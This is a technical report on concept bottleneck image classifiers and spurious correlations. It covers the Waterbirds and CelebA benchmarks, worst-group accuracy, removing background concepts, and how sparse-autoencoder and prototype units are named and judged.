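# Keeping and removing concepts in concept bottleneck models: effects on worst-group accuracy under spurious correlations

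## Concept bottleneck models and spurious correlations

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is an image classifier that first scores a list of named concepts, such as "webbed feet" or "beach", and then picks a class from those scores alone. Each concept has its own unit, so researchers can delete some units and see how the classifications change. They use such deletions to study classifiers that reach the right answer by relying on the wrong part of the image.

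Suppose a classifier is trained to separate waterbirds from landbirds on photographs in which nearly all waterbirds are on water and nearly all landbirds are on land. If it classifies new photographs of the same sort correctly, it may be relying on the bird's shape and plumage, or equally on the background, which alone would give the right answer almost every time. Photographs in which bird and background disagree, such as a gull in a forest, help distinguish these cases because a classifier that relies on the background will tend to get them wrong. But a wrong answer does not show which feature caused it, and the internal values of an ordinary neural network are not labeled. In a CBM, one can delete the concepts that describe the background, or the ones that describe the bird, and count the errors again.

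### The two-step classifier

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its present name and notation. A concept extractor $g$ turns an image $x$ into $k$ numbers, one score per concept. A final layer $f$ turns those scores into the prediction:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

In a classifier, $f$ is usually a sparse linear function. It computes a score (or logit) for each class as a weighted sum of the concept scores, then predicts the class with the highest score. The image can affect the prediction only through $g(x)$. If another path from the image to the class bypassed the concepts, it could carry the same information as a concept, and changing that concept's score would no longer show what the concept contributes. Koh and colleagues give this as the main drawback of adding such a side channel.

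Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) were in use before they had that name. Koh and colleagues cite two systems from 2009, one by Kumar and co-authors for faces and one by Lampert and co-authors for animals. Networks that predict the class directly from pixels soon overtook these systems in accuracy. Their 2020 paper added a simple method for turning such a network into a CBM, by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and adding a penalty when a neuron's output differs from its concept label. On a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, the best CBM misclassified 19.9 percent of test images, compared with 17.5 percent for the same network without concept labels. That CBM learned its two steps jointly, so the class labels could change the concept scores, but about 97 percent of its concept predictions still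 matched the concept labels.

Concept labels were expensive to collect, and those in the bird data were also noisy. Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote per species, so if most crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow got that label. Later work has mostly tried to do without concept labels on the training images. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) started from a trained network and located concepts in it using labelled images from other datasets. Where they had no such images, they used CLIP, a model that places images and their captions close together in one vector space, so that the vector for the word "stripes" can serve as the concept. They took their word lists from ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday facts (a cat has whiskers, for example). *Explain via Any Concept* (2024) reviews work that uses a language model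 to list relevant concepts and CLIP to score them. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) describes an approach that starts without a list. An algorithm breaks the network's own features into recurring parts, and a person then has to work out what each part stands for.

This change in where concepts come from affects whether a CBM has explicit concepts for misleading backgrounds. A list of bird attributes written by ornithologists would not include water, but a list from a language model, or from the network's own features, may well include "lake" or "bamboo". Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, regard this as partly an advantage. They argue that a CBM with hand-picked concepts can also learn from the background, but that the background information is then hidden inside other concepts, whereas a user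 can find and delete a "lake" unit.

### Why training produces shortcuts

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not where people use the model. A shortcut is a spuriously correlated feature that a model actually uses to predict. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) observe in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that many papers treat the two terms as synonyms. The distinction matters here because the correlation is a property of the photographs and can exist whether or not a given model uses it.

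*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many cases of shortcut learning. Networks that recognise cows on grassland fail on cows at the beach. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, in part from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine this with how common pneumonia was there. Collecting more pictures does not reliably help, because cows mostly stand on grass and a larger collection will show the same pattern.

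An ordinary test does not reveal the problem either, because the training and test images usually come from a random split of one collection, so any correlation in the training images is also in the test images. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network trained to tell drawings of stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position instead of shape.

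Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the training images, so the network can learn any feature that reduces those errors. If 95 percent of the birds are on their usual background, a network that detects only the background is right 95 percent of the time, and the remaining 5 percent of images contribute little to the total error. Geirhos and colleagues add that cross-entropy, the most common training loss, makes networks more likely to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

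This does not explain why a network would rely on the background when the bird predicts the label at least as well. Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the image. In one experiment, they made images containing a circle and a square, each with a colour that correlated with the class. When they enlarged the circle, ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would, even when the square was more predictive. Backgrounds usually take up more of a photograph than the animal does, so the same effect could plausibly lead networks to rely on them.

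They then trained ResNet-18 on bird photographs, holding the bird's predictivity at 99 percent and varying the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where background and bird agreed and dropped on images where they disagreed, by far more than it did for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background, cutting patches out of it or removing its colour raised accuracy on the disagreeing images again. This is fairly direct evidence that ease of detection, as well as correlation, contributes to the shortcut.

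It is less clear that the same holds for a linear model, and the final layer of a CBM is usually linear. Hermann and colleagues proved, on the assumption that images of a class vary little, that a linear network has no bias towards the more available feature, while a network with a common non-linear unit (the ReLU) does. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dropped the small-variation assumption and asked a somewhat different question, namely what happens when some kinds of image are much more common than others. They treat the training data as clusters, for instance waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Cluster $k$ holds a share $\pi_k$ of the images and has its centre at $\mu_k$, and $\bar{\sigma}^2$ is the average variance within clusters. If the centres lie at right angles to one another, the linear function with the smallest squared error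 gives the direction of cluster $k$ a weight of size

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\bar{\sigma}^2 + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

With no variance, $\pi_k$ cancels and rare clusters count as much as common ones, but with variance the common clusters dominate. For example, if the two classes are equally frequent, 95 percent of each is on its usual background, and every centre has length 1, then each cluster with the usual background holds 47.5 percent of the images and each unusual one 2.5 percent. At $\bar{\sigma}^2 = 1$ their weights are about 0.32 and 0.02, a ratio of roughly thirteen to one. The model also learns the common clusters faster, because during training the error along the direction of cluster $k$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda_k t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ is time and $\lambda_k = \bar{\sigma}^2 + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2$.

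The theory covers linear networks on idealised data. Lim and colleagues also tested ResNet-18 on bird and face photographs, and found that the labels the network effectively followed were closer to its fast-learning directions than the true labels were. They had identified those labels by inspecting the network's own predictions, so the test is not fully independent. Still, a linear final layer does not seem to protect against spurious correlations. If "lake" is among the concepts and lakes are correlated with waterbirds in the training data, the layer will probably give "lake" a substantial weight.

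### Correcting one image and deleting a concept for all

In CBM papers, "intervention" can mean correcting a wrong concept score for a single image while the model is in use, or deleting a concept unit for every image. This report calls the second "removal". Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the first a local edit and the second a global edit.

Per-image correction is the older of the two and the one Koh and colleagues had in mind. For example, a radiologist notices that the model scored an artefact on an X-ray as a bone spur and sets that score to its true value. The final layer then recomputes the prediction. In their simulation on knee X-rays, correcting two of ten concepts cut the typical error in the severity grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

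Correcting concepts by hand is laborious, though. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure as a loop in which a rule picks a concept, typically the one whose score is nearest to 0.5 and therefore least certain, the expert supplies its true value, the prediction updates, and the rule picks again. For a basic CBM on the 200 bird species, raising accuracy from around 68 percent to 90 percent took an average of 13 corrections per image. Singhi and colleagues trained an extra module that adjusts related concepts after each correction, which in some cases cut the number of corrections by more than 70 percent, although the expert still has to start again with each new image.

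For a systematic shortcut there is a more basic obstacle than labour. Suppose that a final layer computes its evidence for "waterbird" as

$$3 \times \text{water} + 2 \times \text{webbed feet} - 2 \times \text{perching feet}$$

and answers "waterbird" whenever the total is above zero. (The numbers are only for illustration.) A landbird in front of a lake has water 1, webbed feet 0 and perching feet 1. The total is 1, and the answer is wrong. Yet all three concept scores are right. There is water in the picture, and an expert who checks the scores against the photograph finds nothing to correct. The fault lies in the weight of 3, which per-image correction never touches. In other photographs the model may also misjudge the feet, and correcting that score may rescue the answer, but the next landbird by a lake meets the same weight.

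Yuksekgonul and colleagues remove a concept by setting its weight to zero, with no further training. In the example, this changes the total to −2 and the answer to "landbird". The zero weight also applies to every later photograph.

Removal works this well only because the example has clean concepts and sensible weights on the feet. Enouen and Galhotra name two ways removal can fail. First, the remaining concepts may partly encode what the user deleted. If the score for "webbed feet" rises whenever the picture contains water, the water still influences the answer after its own unit is removed. Second, the model may have relied so heavily on the deleted concepts that the rest are not enough for a good decision. In their experiments, removal improved accuracy on the hardest images for one kind of model and reduced it for another.

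### Keeping only the bird concepts, and removing only them

Removing concepts can also test what a model relies on, even if no one wants to repair it. Enouen and Galhotra mention that an expert may delete concepts that ought to matter to see what the model would use instead. For the bird classifier, the test would compare two edits of the original model, one that keeps only the concepts describing birds and one that deletes only those concepts. Each edited model's accuracy would be measured on the images where the background doesn't match the bird.

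If the background was misleading the classifier, and the bird concepts carry usable information of their own, keeping only the bird concepts should raise accuracy on images where the background and bird conflict. Removing the bird concepts should lower accuracy on these images, since little remains except the background, which points to the wrong class. The same removal should do much less harm on images where the background and bird agree, because there the background points to the right class. Comparing the two kinds of image is useful because a model that had simply lost information it needed would be expected to get worse on both.

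A collapse in accuracy after the bird concepts are removed shows that the final layer can classify by background, but it doesn't establish that the background was deciding the answers in the complete model. Without the bird concepts, even small background weights decide the class. An improvement when only the bird concepts are kept is more direct evidence that the background affected the complete model's answers, because it means the deleted concepts had been turning right answers into wrong ones.

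## Benchmarks with misleading backgrounds and the measure of worst-group accuracy

This comparison requires many photographs in which the background doesn't match the bird, with both labeled. Ordinary collections contain few such photographs and rarely label the background. The experiments therefore use benchmarks whose makers chose, or at least recorded, the misleading feature, and whose test images often break the pattern in the training images.

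### Waterbirds and Waterbirds-100

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced Waterbirds, the usual benchmark for this problem. Each image combines a bird from CUB, the same 11,788 photographs on which Koh and colleagues tested their CBM, with a background from Places, a collection of scene photographs. The 200 species are grouped into two classes, waterbird and landbird. Because the background for each bird can be chosen, the correlation can have any strength. In the standard version, 95 percent of each class is on its usual background in training. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, list the training counts, shown here beside the test counts.

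| Group | Training images | Share of training | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 72.9% | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| All | 4,795 | | 5,794 |

Another 1,199 images form a validation set for choosing settings. The three sets total 11,788 images, so each CUB photograph appears once. The test set is balanced within each class, with half the landbirds and half the waterbirds on each background. Garg and colleagues describe it as balanced across groups, but it has three and a half times as many landbirds as waterbirds. A classifier that used only the background would get exactly half of the test images right.

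Sagawa and colleagues released scripts that can change the backgrounds and the relative group sizes, so variants are easy to make. In Waterbirds-100, every training landbird is on land and every training waterbird is on water, while the test images still have no correlation between bird and background. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) used this version in *Discover-then-Name* for their experiment on keeping and removing bird concepts.

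In the standard version of Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in 95 percent of training images. The other 240 images contradict the background rule, and a training method can find them and give them more weight. Waterbirds-100 has no such images, so classifying by the background fits the training labels as well as classifying by the bird. Popular corrections that rebalance the groups cannot run on it because they need images from every group, as Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. The preference for the bird must come from something other than the labels, such as a person who reads the concept names and knows that a lake is not part of a bird. This makes Waterbirds-100 a natural test for concept removal, and a harder one than the standard version, which most published Waterbirds scores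 use.

### MetaShift, CelebA and ISIC

MetaShift groups real photographs of a class by what else appears in them. One common task is to distinguish cats, which are mostly indoors in the training images, from dogs, which are mostly outdoors. In another, the training images show a type of furniture with one animal (beds with dogs) and the test images show it with a different one (beds with cats). Real photographs have no pasting errors, but pictures of beds with dogs may differ from pictures of beds with cats in more than the animal, so it is harder to attribute a drop in accuracy to a single feature.

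CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities, with 40 yes-or-no labels for each face. The usual task is to tell whether the hair is blond, and the misleading feature is gender. Garg and colleagues report that only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images (0.85 percent) show blond men. About 2 percent of the men and 24 percent of the women are blond, so being male is strong evidence against blond hair, while being female leaves hair color uncertain. Women who are not blond nominally break the pattern, yet they are the largest group, with 71,629 images. A group that breaks the pattern is therefore not always rare on CelebA, whereas on Waterbirds it is. Some of the hair labels are also wrong, which Delzer and Bender mention as a further difficulty.

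ISIC is an archive of skin-lesion photographs, and the task is to separate benign lesions from malignant ones. The misleading feature is a coloured patch on the skin, which appears mostly beside benign lesions. Other versions of the task use rulers or ink marks instead. The version that Garg and colleagues test has only three groups because it has no malignant lesions with a patch. This omission is unfortunate because a classifier that takes a patch as a sign of a benign lesion would make its most dangerous mistakes on those images. They also score ISIC by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. Since AUROC is not an accuracy, it should not appear in the same column as worst-group accuracies from the other benchmarks.

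### Group accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the background gap

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, define a group as a pair $(y, a)$ of a class label and a value of the spurious feature. Waterbirds has two classes and two backgrounds, hence four groups. Group accuracy is the share of a group's images that the model classifies correctly:

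$$\text{Acc}(y,a) = \frac{\text{correctly classified images in group } (y,a)}{\text{all images in group } (y,a)}$$

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these values:

$$\text{WGA} = \min_{(y,a)} \text{Acc}(y,a)$$

The background gap is defined separately for each class, as accuracy on the matched group minus accuracy on the mismatched one:

$$\text{Gap}(y) = \text{Acc}(y,\text{matched}) - \text{Acc}(y,\text{mismatched})$$

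Before Rao and colleagues changed any concepts, their model correctly classified 98.6 percent of landbirds on land, 71.3 percent of landbirds on water, 57.5 percent of waterbirds on land and 93.3 percent of waterbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy was therefore 57.5 percent. The accuracy gap between backgrounds was 27.3 points for landbirds and 35.8 points for waterbirds.

Neither measure is enough alone. A classifier that labels every bird a landbird has accuracies of 100, 100, 0 and 0 percent on the four groups. Its worst-group accuracy is zero, but both gaps are also zero because it ignores the background. A low worst-group accuracy can therefore come from a general bias towards one class. The gap removes that bias by comparing birds of the same class, but it also shrinks if the model merely gets worse on the matched groups. A model with 60 percent accuracy in every group has no gap,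 despite performing poorly. Deleting concepts can bias a model towards one class and lower its accuracy on the matched groups at the same time, so it is safest to look at all four accuracies.

Rao and colleagues put both mismatched groups under the heading "Worst Groups" and don't report the minimum. Neither column is always the worst-group accuracy. In the example above, the worst-group accuracy is 57.5, but the landbird column shows 71.3 and the average of the two columns is 64.4. Readers can find the worst-group accuracy by taking the lowest of the four group accuracies in the results.

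The worst group is not always a mismatched one, particularly after a correction. Delzer and Bender retrained the final layer of a network on images of small squares, where background brightness was the misleading feature. After retraining in one run, a group common in the training data had the lowest accuracy, and the rare group had overtaken it. A table that tracks only the initially worst groups would make such a correction look like a clear success.

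### Two meanings of "overall accuracy"

Papers usually report an overall figure beside the worst group. It can mean the share of all test images that the model gets right, in which case large groups count for more. It can also mean the plain average of the group accuracies. On Waterbirds these differ because of the surplus of landbirds. For the four accuracies above, weighting by images gives

$$\frac{2255\,(98.6 + 71.3) + 642\,(57.5 + 93.3)}{5794} \approx 82.8$$

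while the plain average is

$$\frac{98.6 + 71.3 + 57.5 + 93.3}{4} \approx 80.2$$

Rao and colleagues report 82.8, so their overall figure is an average over images. The same group sizes also reproduce the two other overall figures in their results, which helps confirm the counts. Delzer and Bender report both kinds of average and use the plain average over groups, which they call average group accuracy, as their main measure.

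The gap between the two averages can be much larger than 2.6 points. A classifier that always answers "landbird" scores 77.8 percent if images count equally and 50 percent if groups do. Average group accuracy can also rise while worst-group accuracy falls. In one of Delzer and Bender's tests on hair colour, retraining the final layer raised average group accuracy from 72.7 to 73.1 percent but lowered worst-group accuracy from 38.2 to 35.8 percent.

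At least one more weighting is in use. Garg and colleagues quote, from earlier papers, a worst-group accuracy of 63.3 percent and an average of 97.3 percent for ordinary training on Waterbirds. With the standard test counts, these figures are incompatible whether the average is taken over images or is the unweighted mean of the group accuracies. Even if the worst group is one of the small ones and the model makes no mistakes elsewhere, the average over images is only 95.9 percent and the unweighted mean is only 90.8 percent. Weighting each group by its share of the training images would allow 97.3 percent, because the rare groups would then have little effect on the average. Such an average is useful for estimating accuracy on new data with the same correlation as the training data, but it is not comparable with Rao and colleagues' 82.8 percent.

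### Sampling error and tuning on group labels

The worst group on Waterbirds is often waterbirds on land, with 642 test images. If the true accuracy on such images is $p$ and the group has $n$ of them, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 57.5 percent this is 1.95 points, and a 95 percent interval extends about 3.8 points either way. At 90 percent the interval is about 2.3 points either way. An improvement of ten points after concepts are removed is thus well beyond chance, and a difference of one point between two good models is not. (Two models tested on the same images share part of this error, so a comparison image by image can be sharper, but the published percentages don't allow it.)

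Taking the minimum over groups tends to underestimate worst-group accuracy slightly, because when several groups have nearly the same true accuracy, the lowest measured one is usually a group whose score came out low by chance. This matters mainly for good models, whose groups have similar accuracies. The formula also leaves out variation between training runs. Garg and colleagues report a spread of 0.9 points for their own method on Waterbirds.

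Tuning pushes scores the other way. Researchers commonly choose a method's settings, such as the learning rate or when to stop training, by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, point out that this holds even for methods with a reputation for not needing group labels. Just Train Twice (JTT), for instance, trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the images that the first got wrong. Neither training run uses group labels, but researchers use them to choose which version of the second model to keep.

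This inflates results in two ways. First, if someone tries a hundred settings and keeps the best, its validation score is partly luck, which a separate test set exposes. Second, the labels help in choosing the settings, and a test set cannot correct for that. The test score measures what the method achieves when somebody already knew about the shortcut and labelled it in the validation images, but in practice the shortcut may be unknown. When Gourabathina and colleagues withheld the labels and chose settings by accuracy on the worst class, JTT and a similar method did substantially worse on a registry of heart patients than ordinary training did.

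Concept removal can also use group labels without anyone noticing. Choosing concepts by reading their names requires no group labels, but someone who removes a few, checks worst-group accuracy and tries again is tuning on those labels, so the final score should be discounted in the same way.

Validation scores can mislead more when the smallest group has fewer images. If the Waterbirds validation set has the same mix as the test set, each of its waterbird groups has about 133 images, and at 90 percent accuracy the standard error is 2.6 percentage points. In most of Delzer and Bender's tests, the rare groups had two validation images each, so their validation accuracy could only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. On one of the hair-colour tasks, validation results were best when a correction was applied at the network's first layer, but test results were best at the sixth.

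### The best current scores

Garg and colleagues compare their method with eight others. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they took the other methods' results from earlier papers, so the training details vary. The table shows some of the worst-group accuracies, in percent.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 63.3 | 40.3 |
| Neural classification trees | none | 88.0 | 86.1 |
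| ExMap | none | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| JTT | validation | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| Deep feature reweighting | validation | 92.1 | 86.9 |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 90.7 | 89.3 |

Garg and colleagues' own method, neural classification trees, sends images that the model gets wrong to separate branches. ExMap clusters heatmaps of what the model responded to and treats the clusters as groups. Group DRO trains on all groups but gives more weight to those with high losses. Deep feature reweighting keeps an ordinary network and retrains only its final layer, using equal numbers of images from each group.

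The top two scores on Waterbirds differ by 0.4 points, or fewer than three images out of 642, so there is no clear winner. The result for deep feature reweighting is perhaps the most relevant to CBMs. It suggests that an ordinarily trained network learns a lot about the birds, and that much of the problem lies in the weights of the final layer, where concept removal also acts. On ISIC, ordinary training reaches an AUROC of 0.957 and the best method reaches 0.959, so that benchmark hardly distinguishes methods that remove a shortcut from methods that leave it alone.

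Scores on Waterbirds may also be close to the highest that its labels allow. The script that builds the dataset counts a species as a waterbird if its name contains any entry from a list, including "tern", which also appears in "eastern" and "western". The script therefore puts Eastern Towhees, Western Meadowlarks and Western Wood Pewees, which are all landbirds, in the waterbird class. CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so these three make up roughly 7 percent of the class. A classifier that recognised every bird correctly would score about 93 percent on each waterbird group, and one that scored much higher would have learned some of the labelling mistakes.

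Pasting birds onto new backgrounds is a flaw that is harder to measure. The bird and the scene may differ in lighting or scale, and a cut-out may keep a rim of its original background, which could reveal something about the bird's real habitat. CLIP learned from ordinary captioned pictures, so its concept scores may be less reliable on these composites.

Delzer and Bender tested whether corrections still work when examples are scarce. They used five image datasets, most of them in two versions: the synthetic squares, smiling faces with a watermark whose opacity is misleading, blond hair, differently coloured tissue slides from two hospitals (Camelyon17), and ovarian follicles, whose size is misleading. The study does not include Waterbirds or CBMs. Except for the follicles, each training set had 800 images, with eight in each rare group. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch, then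 applied five corrections to the same networks. The table gives worst-group accuracies, in percent, for the versions in which both mismatched groups are rare, and for the follicles.

| Task | Uncorrected | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Smiling | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
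| Blond hair | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

P-ClArC is the closest of these to concept removal. It estimates the direction in the network's feature space that encodes the misleading feature, replaces each image's value along that direction with a constant, and then trains the later layers slightly further. It raised average group accuracy on every task but never achieved the highest score. RR-ClArC penalises the network during training for sensitivity to that direction. CFKD edits images until the network's prediction changes. If a teacher judges that the true class is unchanged, the edited image is added to the training set with its original label.

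CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine cases, but it had help that the other methods lacked. Its teacher was a second network that Delzer and Bender had trained on balanced data to stand in for a human expert. Deep feature reweighting was at a disadvantage because in most cases it had only 32 images to retrain on, and the network already classified nearly all of them correctly, which left little error to learn from. Its weak results here are consistent with its 92.1 percent on Waterbirds, but they show how much that score depends on having plenty of labelled images from every group.

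The four other methods also require each image's group label. Delzer and Bender tried to infer these labels with spectral relevance analysis, which maps what contributed to each of the network's answers and then clusters the maps. It worked well for the brightness of the squares, although a person usually had to draw the clusters by hand. For smiling faces, only 20 percent of the images it assigned to one rare group belonged there. For blond hair, it produced no usable groups because the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender. The data apparently contained a second, accidental spurious correlation, which worst-group accuracy computed over gender and hair colour would not reveal.

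## How concept units are made, named and marked as shortcuts

People can find shortcuts by reading a CBM's concepts only if each unit responds to what its name or example pictures suggest, and if they can tell which concepts should influence the class. How well each condition holds depends considerably on where the units come from.

### Text concepts scored with CLIP

A text concept is a phrase that CLIP's text network has turned into a vector $c$. The unit's score for an image with CLIP vector $a$ is the cosine similarity

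$$\cos(a,c) = \frac{a \cdot c}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Yuksekgonul and colleagues divide $a \cdot c$ by $\lVert c\rVert^2$ instead, which gives the same number when both vectors have length 1.

CLIP gives every phrase a vector and therefore a score, even if it can't recognise what the phrase describes in an image. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that CLIP captures everyday concepts such as "red" and "thorns" but is less reliable on specialised ones such as "blue whitish veils", a warning sign in skin lesions. For concepts with labelled images, they trained a linear classifier on 50 pairs of images with and without the concept, and used the direction that separated them as $c$. Text concepts still gave the more accurate CBM on CIFAR-100, a standard image dataset with 100 classes (60 percent against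 52), though the text list was also three times as long.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues took only certain relations from ConceptNet, namely what a class is, has, is part of or is made of, and what properties it has. For a bird, those relations should yield beaks and feathers but few habitats. Enouen and Galhotra deliberately included backgrounds. Their Waterbirds list combines a general set of textures, scenes and household objects, such as "beach", "bamboo" and "bathtub", with the CUB bird attributes turned into phrases. They added the attributes because the general set had no concepts that distinguished the birds themselves well, so a user who deleted every background would have been left without a usable model. Some of the phrases are odd ("forked tail tail", "upright-perching water-like body"), and it is unclear how well CLIP's vectors for them match the intended features.

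### Units that a sparse autoencoder discovers

Rao and colleagues reverse the order, finding units first and naming them afterwards. They start from CLIP's image vector, which has 1,024 numbers in the version they used for Waterbirds-100. A single one of these numbers rarely corresponds to a recognisable concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) therefore rewrites the vector as a sum of a few vectors from a larger set, in this case 8,192. It computes

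$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_E^{\top} a), \qquad \hat{a} = \sum_c z_c\, p_c$$

where the ReLU turns negative values into zero, $z_c$ is the activation of unit $c$, and $p_c$ is that unit's decoder vector. Training adjusts the encoder weights $W_E$ and the decoder vectors to minimise

$$\lVert \hat{a} - a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is $\lambda_1$ times the sum of all activations, so an active unit has to reduce the error by at least as much as it adds to the penalty.

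Suppose there is only one unit, $p_c$ has length 1, and the image vector is exactly $s\,p_c$. The loss is then $(s - z_c)^2 + \lambda_1 z_c$, which is smallest at $z_c = s - \lambda_1/2$, or at zero if $s$ is below $\lambda_1/2$. The penalty therefore sets weak activations to zero and lowers strong ones by $\lambda_1/2$. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, warn that this shrinkage can hide subtle concepts. In a CBM, those concepts are also hidden from the classifier, since the final layer receives only $z$. An alternative is to keep a fixed number of the strongest units and set the rest to zero, but then simple and crowded images get the same number of concepts. Zaigrajew and colleagues train with several such limits at once.

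Rao and colleagues trained their autoencoder without labels on CC3M, a collection of about three million web images. The units were therefore learned before anyone chose a classification task, and they include backgrounds that nobody specified. They found no units for bird body parts of the kind that CUB lists, which they attributed to the size and nature of the collection. A bird classifier built on these units has to rely on coarse concepts such as "gull".

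For the names, they took the 20,000 most frequent English words and computed CLIP's text vector $t_v$ for each word $v$. A unit gets the word whose vector is most similar to its decoder vector:

$$\text{name}(c) = \arg\max_{v}\, \cos(p_c, t_v)$$

(Their formula has "arg min", but their text makes clear that they mean the closest word.) The reasoning is that if only unit $c$ is active, the reconstructed image vector is a multiple of $p_c$, so $p_c$ should resemble CLIP's vector for a picture containing only that concept. CLIP's training also pulls picture vectors towards the vectors of their captions.

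The rule always returns a word, however poor the best match is. Rao and colleagues found two units both named "bridge". When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each unit got the correct name. When they removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent bridge of each kind. Someone checking a classifier for background concepts might well miss that "lisbon" meant a bridge. *MedSAE* (2025), which applies sparse autoencoders to a medical version of CLIP, does not use a fixed vocabulary because a good medical one is hard to build. Instead, a language model that accepts images describes what the pictures that activate a unit have in common.

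### Prototypes that users judge by example

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) introduces a classifier whose units have no names. Each unit, or prototype, stands for a recurring kind of image patch, and users judge it from the ten training-image patches that activate it most.

In one version, the network divides the picture into a grid of 26 by 26 cells and computes 768 numbers for each cell, one per prototype. A softmax makes the numbers in a cell positive and forces them to sum to one, which pushes the cell towards a single prototype. If $z_{h,w,d}$ is the value of prototype $d$ in the cell at row $h$ and column $w$, the prototype's score for the whole image is its highest value anywhere:

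$$p_d = \max_{h,w} z_{h,w,d}$$

A sparse final layer without negative weights adds up the scores for each class.

The prototypes first take shape without class labels. The network receives two altered copies of a picture, which a person would still regard as alike, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_A = -\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} \log\left(z'_{h,w} \cdot z''_{h,w}\right)$$

where $z'_{h,w}$ and $z''_{h,w}$ are the lists of prototype values for the same cell in the two copies, and $HW$ is the number of cells. The loss is zero when both copies assign every cell wholly to the same prototype. One prototype could achieve this by claiming every cell, so another term penalises prototypes that appear nowhere in a batch of images. Training with class labels follows, and adjusts the prototypes as well as the final layer. Common backgrounds can easily become prototypes in this way. Of the six most active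 prototypes in a PIP-Net that Enouen and Galhotra trained on Waterbirds, two showed bamboo.

### How well names and examples fit

Rao and colleagues tested the words they had assigned to autoencoder units as names in an internal survey with 22 respondents. They drew five units at random from the 2,000 whose decoder vectors best matched their assigned words, five from the middle 4,192 and five from the 2,000 with the poorest match. For comparison, they added nine of CLIP's original 1,024 dimensions, which they had named by another method. Respondents saw each unit's word and its top twelve images, four from each of three collections. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the images shared a recognisable concept and, if so, whether the word described it.

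The autoencoder units were rated more consistent than CLIP's own dimensions. Consistency fell with the cosine similarity between unit and word, and the units with the lowest similarity were rated poorly. Most of the consistent units had fitting names, but some did not. A user could therefore reasonably distrust any name with a low similarity. However, the sample has only five units per group, and respondents who have just read "window" may notice windows they would otherwise have missed. The top twelve images are also a poor guide to weaker activations, which the final layer uses as well.

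Rao and colleagues also compared the units with existing human labels, and the results were weaker. They used scene photographs in which people had labelled 102 attributes, and took these attributes as the vocabulary. For each image, they divided the number of attributes that both the units and the labels assigned by the number that either assigned. This overlap averaged 18.3 percent. Scoring the attributes directly with CLIP's text vectors gave 22.0 percent, so discovering units first did not improve accuracy here. Zaigrajew and colleagues used the same naming rule with an added validation step, and verified a little over 120 concepts in autoencoders with thousands of units. The remaining units may represent concepts missing from the vocabulary, or they may not match anything a person would recognise.

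Even a good name can mislead, because CLIP has spurious correlations of its own. For example, Rao and colleagues' "plane" unit is active on a picture of an airport terminal.

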